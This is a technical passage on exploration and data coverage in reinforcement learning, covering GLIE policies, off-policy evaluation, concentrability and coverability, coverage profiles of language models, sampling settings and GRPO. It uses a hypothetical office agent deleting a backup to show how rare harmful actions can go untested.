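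Ameloot's own learner starts with every action allowed. If an action triggers a warning or leads to a situation where no allowed action remains, the learner permanently rules it out in situations with the same observed features. The set of allowed actions can only shrink, so it must eventually stop changing, whether the run is fair or not. From then on, the agent receives no more warnings in trials that begin where it still has an allowed action. But Ameloot points out that an unfair run makes this easier, because harmful actions can remain allowed if nothing reveals the harm. An office agent that never encountered a full disk in training may still be allowed to delete the backup when the disk fills up.

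Q-learning needs more from the environment than fairness. Ameloot simulated an action whose reward alternates between 5 for 800 uses and −10 for the next 800. Both rewards would occur infinitely often, but with a constant learning rate of 0.25 the estimate keeps swinging between high and low. Shrinking the learning rate would average out the rewards in this case, but not if each block were twice as long as the one before, because the average reward would then swing forever between about 0 and −5. Watkins and Dayan avoid the problem by assuming fixed probabilities, as in stochastic fairness.

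### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

The convergence theorem for Q-learning holds for many ways of choosing actions during learning. An agent that always chooses at random ends up with a correct table but never uses it to choose actions. A greedy agent does use its table, always taking the action with the highest entry, but the table can stay wrong. Suppose all entries start at zero and the office agent first delivers the report by mail, for a reward of 1. The entry for mailing then stays above zero, so the greedy agent keeps choosing mail and never learns whether sharing the file would have earned more, even if the reward for sharing was 2.

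Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describe a compromise that they call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. A policy is GLIE if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the agent chooses greedily with probability one.

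If a Q-learning agent follows a GLIE policy and can keep returning to every state, both its Q-table and its behavior become optimal. Purely greedy learning has no such general guarantee, although Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it has had impressive successes, including the best backgammon program of its time.

They developed GLIE mainly for Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its table using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The values in the table therefore include the reward the agent loses by exploring. In one of their three-state examples, an action is worth 75.8 and its alternative 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the alternative is better, at 58.8 compared with 58.6, because the first action leads to a state where a random choice can lose reward. Sarsa can therefore learn the values for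 optimal behavior only if exploration fades away.

Exploration that fades too fast violates the first condition. Suppose that at its nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/n by picking one of its ten tools at random, and otherwise chooses greedily. Each tool then has a 1/(10n) chance of being picked through exploration. An event happens infinitely often if its probabilities at successive visits add up to infinity, and only finitely often if the sum is finite. This follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a theorem of probability that Singh and colleagues use in an extended form. Each tool's chances add up to infinity because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent explores every tool infinitely often.

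But the sum grows extremely slowly. Over the first million visits it comes to about 14.4, so the agent explores each tool about 1.4 times on average, and there is a 24 per cent chance that it never explores deletion. It would need about 10^43 visits to average ten explorations per tool.

With an exploration rate of 1/n², the sum is only about 1.64 however long the agent runs. The agent stops exploring after finitely many tries, and there is an 84 per cent chance that exploration never selects a given tool. The table compares these rates with two others for a single state.

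| Exploration rate at visit n | Average explorations per tool in a million visits | Explores forever? | Greedy in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100, constant | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 1/n^0.4 | About 660 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/n | About 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/n² | About 0.16 | No | Yes |

*Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a proof for rates like 1/n^0.4, where the exponent can be any number between 0 and 1/2 and n counts all the agent's steps, not only its visits to one state. The proof relies on the agent spending at least a fixed share of its time in each state.

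A constant exploration rate has another drawback. Singh and colleagues observe that if the learning rate shrinks to zero while exploration continues, the agent keeps making discoveries it can no longer learn from.

### A lock with ten tools

The first GLIE condition applies only to states that the agent visits infinitely often. To ensure that these include every state, Singh and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) makes an equivalent assumption and shows that Q-learning needs it even to converge in the limit. An irreversible deletion violates the assumption unless someone restores the office.

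Even when every state is reachable, an agent can take a very long time to reach some of them. For example, an archive might open only after n correct tool calls in a row, where one of ten tools is correct at each step and any other sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that chooses at random succeeds in a given attempt with probability 1/10^n, so it needs 10^n attempts on average. At one attempt per second, that takes about 12 days for six steps and 32 years for nine.

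After 10,000 attempts at the six-step lock, the agent has reached the first step 10,000 times and, on average, the second 1,000 times and the third 100 times. It has almost certainly tried every tool at each of these three steps, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it has never reached the sixth. A record of which tools the agent has tried in the states it often visits would therefore look complete even if the agent had never reached the last step.

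An agent with an exploration rate of 1/n does far worse, even though it satisfies the conditions for convergence in the limit. All its entries are zero until the archive first opens, so they don't favor the correct tool. If the agent breaks ties by always picking the same wrong tool, it gets past the first step an average of only about 1.4 times in its first million attempts.

The delay comes from exploring at random. An agent that can see how far it has got, and remembers which tools have failed at each step, rules out one tool with every failed attempt. There are nine wrong tools at each of the six steps, so it opens the archive within 55 attempts. If the agent can see only whether the archive is open, it has to search a million possible sequences, which takes about 500,000 attempts on average even if it never repeats one. How quickly an agent can try everything depends on what it can observe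 as well as on how often it explores.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems guarantee that the estimates become correct in the limit. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) confirms that an agent that then chooses greedily from its table also becomes optimal. The theorems don't guarantee that the agent behaves well while it learns. To satisfy Watkins and Dayan's condition, the office agent must keep deleting the backup on a full disk, however much evidence it has that this is a bad idea. With an exploration rate of 1/n, the deletions become rarer, but their total still grows without limit. Ameloot's avoidance learner doesn't use this kind of random exploration, because the agent would keep running into the harm it is supposed to avoid.

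Convergence in the limit also doesn't guarantee that learning finishes by any particular time. Ameloot and Van den Bussche prove that on a reducible task, each trial eventually takes no more steps than there are states, but their theorem doesn't bound how long learning takes to reach that point. They do offer a test for whether the policy is final, but it requires a complete map of the task, which an observer may have but the agent does not. The policy is final once every state it can lead to is also one from which it is certain to reach the reward.

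Stopping too early is a practical problem even when the system's probabilities are known. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues recount in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that, until about a decade earlier, popular model checkers approached the true probability from below with no sound rule for when to stop, so a program could report that it had finished while still far from the right answer. The remedy was to compute an upper bound as well and stop when the two bounds were close. If the probabilities are unknown and the analyst can only sample the system, the bounds are correct with high probability but not with certainty.

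Nanda and Chen give a convergence rate for Q-learning. To bring the average error of the worst entry below ξ, the agent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ξ², so an estimate ten times as accurate takes about a hundred times as many steps. The constant of proportionality depends on the agent's exploration settings and on how hard it is to move around the environment, so a developer who doesn't know the environment can't use the formula to predict how long training will take. The result also applies to agents whose choices shift smoothly as their estimates change, but Nanda and Chen know of no such analysis for the common method of choosing greedily except for an occasional random action.

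The guarantees also don't carry over to neural networks. Watkins and Dayan report that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly if the agent stores its estimates in anything other than a table. Changing one entry in a table leaves the others alone, but a network uses the same weights to produce many estimates, so training on one situation can change the estimates for others. A table is impractical for an agent built on a language model, because its state includes the history of the interaction and there are far too many possible histories. The network has to generalize from similar situations, and this often works. Nanda and Chen mention the deep Q-network, which reached human-level performance on Atari games, but the evidence for that success is measured scores, not a convergence theorem. Even if the office agent has deleted thousands of backups in training, later training on other tasks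 can change its estimate of what a deletion is worth.

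## How is coverage measured when data are finite?

The convergence theorems describe an agent that never stops collecting data. A developer has a finite number of runs, which an earlier version of the agent may have produced. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed log of such runs and cannot try new actions. Coverage is then a matter of degree, and whether the log covers enough depends on which policy the developer wants to learn or evaluate.

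### Judging one policy from another's logs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 logged runs of the old office agent and wants to know how much reward a new version would earn, without running it. This requires a support condition, which is that the old policy must have had a positive probability of doing anything the new one may do. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states the condition for pairs of state and action. If the new policy can visit a pair that the data have no chance of containing, the logs cannot identify what that pair contributes to the new policy's reward without additional assumptions. For example, if the old agent never deleted the backup on a full disk and the new one sometimes will, a million more logs from the old agent won't show how the deletion affects reward.

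When the condition holds, the developer can reweight the logged runs. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, related several such methods for reinforcement learning to importance sampling, a classical statistical technique. The probability of a run is a product with two factors per step, the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment responds as it did. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel when one divides the run's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. What remains is the importance weight:

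weight = [new(a₁|s₁) / old(a₁|s₁)] × [new(a₂|s₂) / old(a₂|s₂)] × … × [new(a_H|s_H) / old(a_H|s_H)]

Here new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and H is the number of steps. The developer multiplies each run's reward by the run's weight and averages the results. A run that the new policy would produce three times as often as the policy that collected the data counts three times, so the estimate is correct on average. The developer doesn't need to know how the environment works to calculate it.

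### The curse of horizon

The weights can become very large because the ratios multiply across steps. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of 2^20, or 1,048,576. Suppose the old agent chose between two tools by a fair coin toss at every step, while the new one always picks the first. A logged run counts only if the old agent picked the first tool all 20 times, which happens about once in a million runs. With 10,000 logged runs, there is about a 99 per cent chance that none counts and the estimate is zero. If one does count, the estimate is about 105 times that run's reward.

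*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a stepwise version of the estimator that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. The variance of this version may still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this contradicts intuition when the logged policy chose at random, since even a moderately large random log should be enough to evaluate any policy. The method compares whole runs and ignores that different runs pass through the same states. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* instead weights single pairs of state and action by how often each policy visits them. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular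 Reinforcement Learning*, report that with finitely many states this reduces the mean squared error to the order of H³/n for n runs of H steps, where H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps. They improve this to H²/n in the limit of many runs. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that if the environment's rules stay the same over time, even a single long run can be enough to evaluate a quite different policy.

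These gains depend on different runs reaching the same states. If the office agent's state includes its whole history, only one sequence of earlier calls leads to each state, and the ratio of visits is again the product of the per-step probability ratios.

Off-policy evaluation can also become impractical when some information is hidden. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs an environment with three actions and at most two hidden states at each step, where the evaluator sees nothing informative until the end. The logged policy has a small memory and gives every action a probability of at least 1/6, and four standard coverage constants are all at most 9. The new policy's value is either 1/4 or 3/4. By the paper's formula, identifying the correct value with 95 per cent probability requires at least 21,000 runs if each has 20 steps,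 and at least about 4 billion if each has 50. Giving every action a minimum probability therefore does not ensure that the logs contain enough data to evaluate a new policy on long runs.

### The concentrability coefficient

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines the concentrability coefficient of a policy as the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it:

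C(policy) = the maximum, over all s and a, of [policy's share of (s, a)] / [data's share of (s, a)]

A simulated office has two states, "space on disk" and "disk full", and two actions, writing a file and deleting the backup. The simulator restores the backup after every deletion. The columns of the table show each state-action pair's share of all steps.

| State and action | Data | Policy that never deletes | Policy that deletes when the disk is full | Policy that always deletes |
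|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space, write | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Space, delete | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Full, write | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, delete | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Coefficient** | | **2** | **10** | **95** |

The policy that never deletes spends 20 per cent of its steps writing to a full disk, and that state-action pair makes up 10 per cent of the data, so the policy's coefficient is 2. The policy that deletes when the disk is full has a coefficient of 10 on the same data. If the data contained no deletions on a full disk, the second policy's coefficient would be infinite, but the first policy's would hardly change.

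The coefficient enters error bounds because it limits how much worse a learner's estimates can be where the policy goes than where the data are. No pair is more than C times as common under the policy as in the data, so the mean squared error under the policy is at most C times the mean squared error in the data. If the error in the data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, an error of at most ε under the policy takes a number of samples proportional to C/ε². *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound of this form, proved by Rashidinejad and colleagues in 2021. To come within ε of the best policy, it is enough to have a number of samples on the order of

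(number of states) × H² × C / ε²

where C is the coefficient of the best policy. Raising C from 2 to 10 multiplies this number by five. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to improve on the policy that collected the data.

### Covering every policy or one good policy

Older results require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. In the example, this requirement makes the coefficient at least 95, because one of those policies always deletes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this uniform coverage as often unrealistic, because the learner has no control over how the data were collected.

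The bound in the survey requires less coverage, since the data have to cover only one good policy. Many algorithms achieve this through pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty when there are fewer observations. A rarely tried action then gets a low estimate unless the data clearly support it, so a lucky reward from one deletion won't mislead the learner. The pessimistic office agent would avoid deleting the backup because it has too little data on deletion, even though it hasn't learned that deletion does harm.

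One can also compare whole runs instead of single steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the coefficient for state-action pairs is always smaller than the one for runs, and that the difference can be exponential. In the coin-tossing example, if the state is just the step number, the coefficient is 2 for pairs and about a million for runs, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which of the two it compares.

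### When good coverage is not enough

If there are too many states for a table, the learner has to generalize, for instance by choosing from a list of candidate value functions. The list is realizable if it contains the true value function. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that realizability and a small concentrability coefficient for every policy don't together guarantee that a learner can do well with a reasonable amount of data.

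The counterexample depends on the choice between action 1 and action 2 at the start. Ignoring discounting, action 1 is worth 3/8. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, and then to a reward of 1 or 0. The learner needs to know whether the probability of a 1 is 1/4, which makes action 2 worse, or 1/2, which makes it better.

The data sample all the intermediate states equally, but action 2 can reach only some of them. The rest are decoys, which lead either to the reward of 0 or to a final state Z whose reward the data never show. The two possible worlds are:

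| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of reward 1 from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Samples that end in reward 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Samples that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The totals in the last two rows are identical, so the learner can't use them to work out which world it is in. It has to see the same intermediate state more than once, and repeats are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even though the coefficient for all policies is at most 16 and the list has only two candidates. For 10^20 states, the number of possible sequences of 20 tool calls with ten options per call, the cube root is about 4.6 million.

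They call the cause over-coverage, because the data include states that no policy can reach. The concentrability coefficient doesn't reflect this problem, since it depends only on how well the data cover the states that policies do reach. A second theorem shows that when the data do come from running policies, the number of samples must grow either with a power of the number of states (up to logarithmic factors), or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or with the number of steps over which rewards still matter.

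A stronger assumption, called completeness, avoids these results. A list is complete if updating any candidate by one step, as in Q-learning, always gives another function on the list. If concentrability also holds, the number of samples that fitted Q-iteration needs doesn't depend on the number of states. But adding a single function to a complete list can make it incomplete, so a richer model may fail a condition that a simpler one meets.

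### Coverability

*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability, which depends on the environment and the class of policies rather than on a data set, as concentrability does. Coverability is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies in the class, even a distribution designed with full knowledge of the environment.

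"The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning" proves that coverability can also be computed as a sum. At a given step, each state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy can reach it. Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives the total for that step, and coverability is the largest total across steps. The total is small if different policies visit much the same state-action pairs.

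In the lock with ten tools, an agent that can see its progress has six possible positions and ten choices at each, so coverability is at most 60. If the agent sees only whether the archive is open, its state before the sixth call is the list of its five earlier calls. For each of the million possible sequences of six calls, some policy produces that sequence with certainty, so coverability is a million.

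Xie and colleagues show that an agent can exploit low coverability without knowing the ideal distribution. Their algorithm, GOLF, keeps all the value functions that still fit its data and acts on the most optimistic one. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. Over T runs, this grows roughly as

H × √(coverability × T × log of the number of candidate functions)

so the average loss per run shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem assumes completeness.

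Xie and colleagues prove that having many texts for the same situation, such as thousands of wordings of a disk warning, does not raise coverability, provided that the text determines the underlying state. This condition may not hold for the office agent, since the text it reads may not reveal whether the backup is the last surviving copy.

There is no equally useful version for a single good policy. Every environment has a data distribution that covers its best policy perfectly, because the data could come from running that policy. The existence of such a distribution therefore doesn't indicate how hard the policy is to find.

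### The coverage profile of a language model

A language model starts with some ability to produce good responses, and further training or repeated sampling can make use of it. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a model is prepared for this with a coverage profile:

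Cov_N = the probability that reference(y|x) / model(y|x) ≥ N

The reference is a policy whose responses the model should cover. The profile is the fraction of responses, drawn from the reference on random prompts, that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does. A low value is good because it means few of the reference's responses are too rare to appear in N samples from the model.

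Developers usually judge training on text by the average loss, the mean of −log model(y|x). This loss and the profile can rank models differently. Suppose each task has one correct response and the reference always gives it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 0.3 on 90% of tasks, 0.0001 on the rest | 0.1 on every task |
| Average loss | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
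| Tasks solved with 100 samples | 90% | Over 99.99% |

Model A has the lower loss because it does better on most tasks, but it almost never solves the rest. Model B is less likely to solve most tasks on the first attempt, but it nearly always solves a task within 100 samples. Chen and colleagues prove that with on the order of N samples, the gap in success between the reference and best-of-N is of the same order as Cov_N.

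The average loss gives an upper bound on the coverage profile. If the excess loss over the reference (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) is D, then Cov_N is at most D / log(N/e). But D generally grows with response length, so for long responses the bound can stay large until N is extremely large, even when far fewer samples would be enough.

Their main theorem explains why ordinary training can nevertheless give good coverage. It concerns the model that gives the n training examples the highest probability, out of a class that contains the true distribution. With high probability, Cov_N is at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

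1. The first reflects how many examples it takes to tell the models in the class apart in fine detail, divided by log N.
2. The second reflects how many it takes to tell them apart coarsely, when models count as different only if their probabilities differ by a factor of about a power of N.

Both terms shrink as n grows, and neither depends explicitly on response length. The proof uses the fact that a model incurs a penalty of at least log N, relative to the true distribution, for each training response it makes N times too unlikely. A model that did this often would fit the training data poorly, so training would not select it.

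Missing a rare response can affect the loss far more than the profile. Suppose a response makes up one in 10,000 of the reference's responses and happens to be missing from the training set. The best-fitting model may then give it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite but raises the profile by only 0.0001, the response's share of the reference.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers. Each graph had four valid paths, and a hidden rule determined which one counted as correct. In fine-tuning, 90 per cent of the graphs followed one rule and 10 per cent followed the opposite rule, and the model could not tell the two kinds apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage improved at first and then deteriorated as the model specialized in the common kind. For large N, the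 coverage profile predicted success with N samples better than the KL divergence did. In a second experiment, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not. These artificial tasks were chosen to bring out the difference between the two measures, so they don't show how often it arises in training a large model.

### Estimating coverage from data

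Most of these quantities depend on something the developer doesn't know. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the coefficient of the best policy can't be computed exactly from data, because the learner is still trying to find that policy. In practice, developers use approximate substitutes, such as estimated ratios of visits or the effective sample size.

Effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the importance weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 runs have weight 1 and one run has weight 99, the effective sample size is about four. This measure helps detect uneven weights, but it can miss a gap in support. Suppose the new agent deletes the backup in 1 per cent of runs, the old one never did, and they otherwise behave alike. Every logged run then has weight 0.99, so 100 logged runs have an effective sample size of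 100. The only sign of the gap is that the weights average slightly less than 1, and ordinary variation in the weights would usually hide it.

The coverage profile has the same difficulty, because no one knows the true probability of a human-written text. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament between saved versions of a model. For each pair, the developer counts how often a rival gives a real example at least N times the probability that the candidate does. The developer then picks the candidate whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the first graph experiment, this procedure chose better models for repeated sampling than the KL divergence did. It ranks the candidates, but it can't detect a response that is missing from the examples and that every candidate makes too unlikely.

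Another approach, used in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), is to average over the models of the environment that remain plausible given the data. The resulting Bayesian concentrability coefficient can be finite when a worst-case coefficient is infinite, so the requirement that it be finite is easier to satisfy. But a conclusion about an action missing from the data then depends on the developer's prior beliefs.

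### Good behavior and harmful behavior

Each of these measures compares data or a model with a target, and most of the theory takes a good policy as the target. Training an agent requires data about what it ought to do, while supporting a safety claim requires evidence about what it might do wrong, so the same data can be good for one purpose and poor for the other. In the office with two states, the log with a coverage coefficient of 2 for the policy that never deletes might contain no deletions on a full disk. It could train a competent agent and still not show what happens when an agent deletes the backup while the disk is full.

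For a claim about a finished agent, the natural target is that agent in the situations where people will use it. If the disk is full at 1 per cent of steps in use but never in testing, the coefficient is infinite, even though the same agent produced both sets of runs.

Matching the situations exactly would lower the coefficient to 1, its minimum, but rare harm could still go unnoticed. The coefficient compares frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the data contain even one example of a rare event such as a deletion. Statisticians have separate methods for bounding the probability of an event that has not occurred. The error bounds also assume rewards within a fixed range. If the penalty for a deletion is 1,000 times the reward for a good report, the developer has to rescale the rewards, and a bound proportional to 1/ε² then requires about a million times as many samples for the same absolute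 accuracy.

A tester could use harmful responses as the reference for the coverage profile. A high value would then be reassuring, but only about the particular responses in the reference. Suppose a million different runs end in a deletion and the agent produces each with probability one in a billion. If the reference always follows one of these runs, the ratio is a billion, yet the agent's chance of causing some deletion is 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues define a version of the profile for tasks with a final answer, which adds up the probabilities of all the responses that lead to that answer. For harmful behavior, a tester would similarly add up the probabilities of all the runs that end in the same damage.

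## Can training be made to try every action?

Infinite exploration is an assumption in a proof, but developers can take steps to make it true. The training program can change how the agent picks its actions, reward it for trying unfamiliar ones, or choose where its runs begin. These methods achieve different things, and each has its own problems with agents built on language models.

### Random actions

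The simplest method replaces a fixed share of the agent's choices with random ones. If the office agent picks one of its ten tools at random in 10 per cent of its steps, every tool has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen at each step, whatever the agent has learned. The developer can confirm this by reading the code. This minimum guarantees infinite exploration in any situation that keeps recurring.

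This minimum applies to single steps. If an outcome requires six particular calls in a row that the agent would never choose itself, random exploration produces them with probability 1 in 10^12. Random exploration also doesn't cause the disk to fill up.

With a language model, the developer has to randomize whole tool calls, because a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 almost never continues a sensible call. Even then, the model may learn little from the result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that such methods learn only from samples that the current model generates. A forced call doesn't come from the model, so the trainer has to scale its effect by an importance weight. Suppose the model gives deletion a probability of one in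 a million and the training program forces it once in 100 steps. The weight is then about 1 in 10,000, and the forced deletion hardly changes the policy. Q-learning avoids this problem because its update doesn't depend on why the agent took the action.

### Entropy bonuses and temperature

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability across its actions. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the actions, where p is an action's probability, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. The trainer multiplies the entropy by a constant β and adds the result to the reward. For a single choice with known rewards, the best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(reward/β).

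At that optimum, every action has a nonzero probability, but some probabilities are tiny. With β = 0.1, an action that earns 1 less than the best one is about 22,000 times less likely. During training, no action is guaranteed a minimum probability, because the bonus depends on the whole distribution. For example, an agent that uses nine of its ten tools equally often and never uses the tenth, which deletes the backup, already has 95 per cent of the maximum entropy.

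Temperature acts when the model samples. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For the office agent that has just read about a full disk, this gives:

| Tool | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.853 | 0.70 | 0.567 |
| Send mail | 0.146 | 0.29 | 0.365 |
| Delete the backup | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.068 |
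| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher temperature makes rare actions more likely, but an action with zero probability stays at zero. It also makes the text worse. If the right token has probability 0.99 at each step and 100,000 wrong ones share the rest equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowers the right token's probability to 0.87. The chance of writing a 30-token tool call correctly then falls from 74 per cent to under 2 per cent. Yue and colleagues found that their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) performed worse at temperatures above 1 because its output became less coherent.

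### Novelty rewards and resets

A novelty reward encourages the agent to try the actions it has tried least. One version adds 1/√n to the estimated value of an action that the agent has taken n times. If deletion is worth 0.5 less than the best tool, the agent deletes the backup four times and then never again, because the bonus is then too small to make up the difference. This version therefore doesn't produce infinite exploration. If the bonus is instead √(log t / n), where t is the number of steps so far, it keeps growing for any tool the agent isn't using, so the agent returns to every tool infinitely often.

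An exploration bonus still requires someone to decide which situations count as the same. If the state includes the agent's whole history, every situation is new and every action in it gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't favor any action over another. If the bonus rewards unfamiliar text, the agent can keep earning it by writing files full of random characters.

Resets let the agent train in situations it rarely reaches. The trainer saves a state of the simulated office and starts some runs from it, which is a practical form of exploring starts. In the six-step lock, an agent that starts after five correct calls opens the archive once in ten random attempts instead of once in a million. Resets can also guarantee that the agent faces a full disk, which assumptions about the agent's own choices cannot guarantee.

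But the trainer has to know that a full disk matters, and needs a simulator that can restore that state. A language-model agent also needs a history to go with the state. If a script writes the earlier messages and tool calls, the agent may start from a history it would never have produced. Training then covers a situation that may not arise in use, much like the unreachable decoys in the counterexample by Foster and colleagues.

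### What the sampler removes

The softmax function gives every token a positive probability. It converts the model's score z for each token into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all tokens.

Many developers then cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and scale up the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Yue and colleagues, for instance, evaluated their models with top-p sampling at p = 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6.

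Suppose each of the office agent's tools corresponds to a single token. At temperature 1, reading a file and sending mail have a combined probability of 0.99, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes deletion, and no number of test runs in that situation would show one. Without the cut-off, the same model deletes the backup once in 100 times. A claim about coverage must therefore specify the sampling settings.

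Truncation still leaves some rare behavior possible, because the sampler applies it one token at a time. It removes any call that contains a very unlikely token, but it can keep a call made up of many moderately unlikely ones. For example, ten tokens with probability 0.1 each can all pass the cut-off, even though the model writes the whole sequence only once in 10 billion attempts.

Even without truncation, a behavior with positive probability may be too rare to be of much use in training. If the behavior has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each attempt, the chance that a group of 16 attempts contains it is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16 per cent. The trainer would have to sample about 625 groups on average to see it once.

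### Groups with equal rewards

GRPO turns the rewards in a group into advantages, which determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of 16 attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 1/16, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. Such a group gives no reward signal, although an entropy bonus or a penalty for drifting from the original model may still change the weights.

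If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts has unequal rewards is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For 16 attempts, this chance is almost 100 per cent when p is 50 per cent, about 15 per cent when p is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, and 0.16 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent. The same factor appears in the analysis in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026).

Training may not discourage a harmful action that the agent has tried if the reward doesn't measure that action. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent files the sales report. All 16 attempts file it, and one of them also deletes the backup. The deletion would count as covered in a log of tool calls, but training does nothing to discourage it because all 16 attempts get the same reward. If instead the attempt with the deletion is the only one that files the report, its high advantage applies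 to the whole attempt, and training makes the deletion more likely.

### Three starting models and one target string

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was sparse, meaning an output earned nothing unless it contained the exact string, and a length penalty discouraged rambling.

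The experiment used three versions of each model. The first was unmodified, the second was trained on a mix of the quotation and other film lines to make the quotation more likely, and the third was trained to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Trained towards the string | Unmodified | Trained away from it |
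|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The largest model did no better than the others when it started without the string. The softmax formula gave the string a positive starting probability, but this didn't help because the training run never sampled it. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52 per cent, needed about 40 training steps before its reward began to rise.

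Clay and colleagues then tried dense rewards, which give partial credit for getting closer to the target. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 per cent with these rewards. On a competition mathematics problem, another model rose from 3.9 per cent to 92.2 per cent with credit for intermediate steps, compared with 10.2 per cent under the sparse reward.

They conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior with vanishing support in the base model. Their results support a weaker claim, because both of these models sometimes produced the target before training. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced it before training, and it stayed at zero with dense rewards too. On the mathematics problem, the version trained away from the answer raised its average reward to about 0.6, the most it could earn without the right answer, but never gave that answer. Designing a dense reward also requires knowing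 what the missing behavior looks like, and developers who want training to uncover unknown behavior don't know that.

### How many successes does training need?

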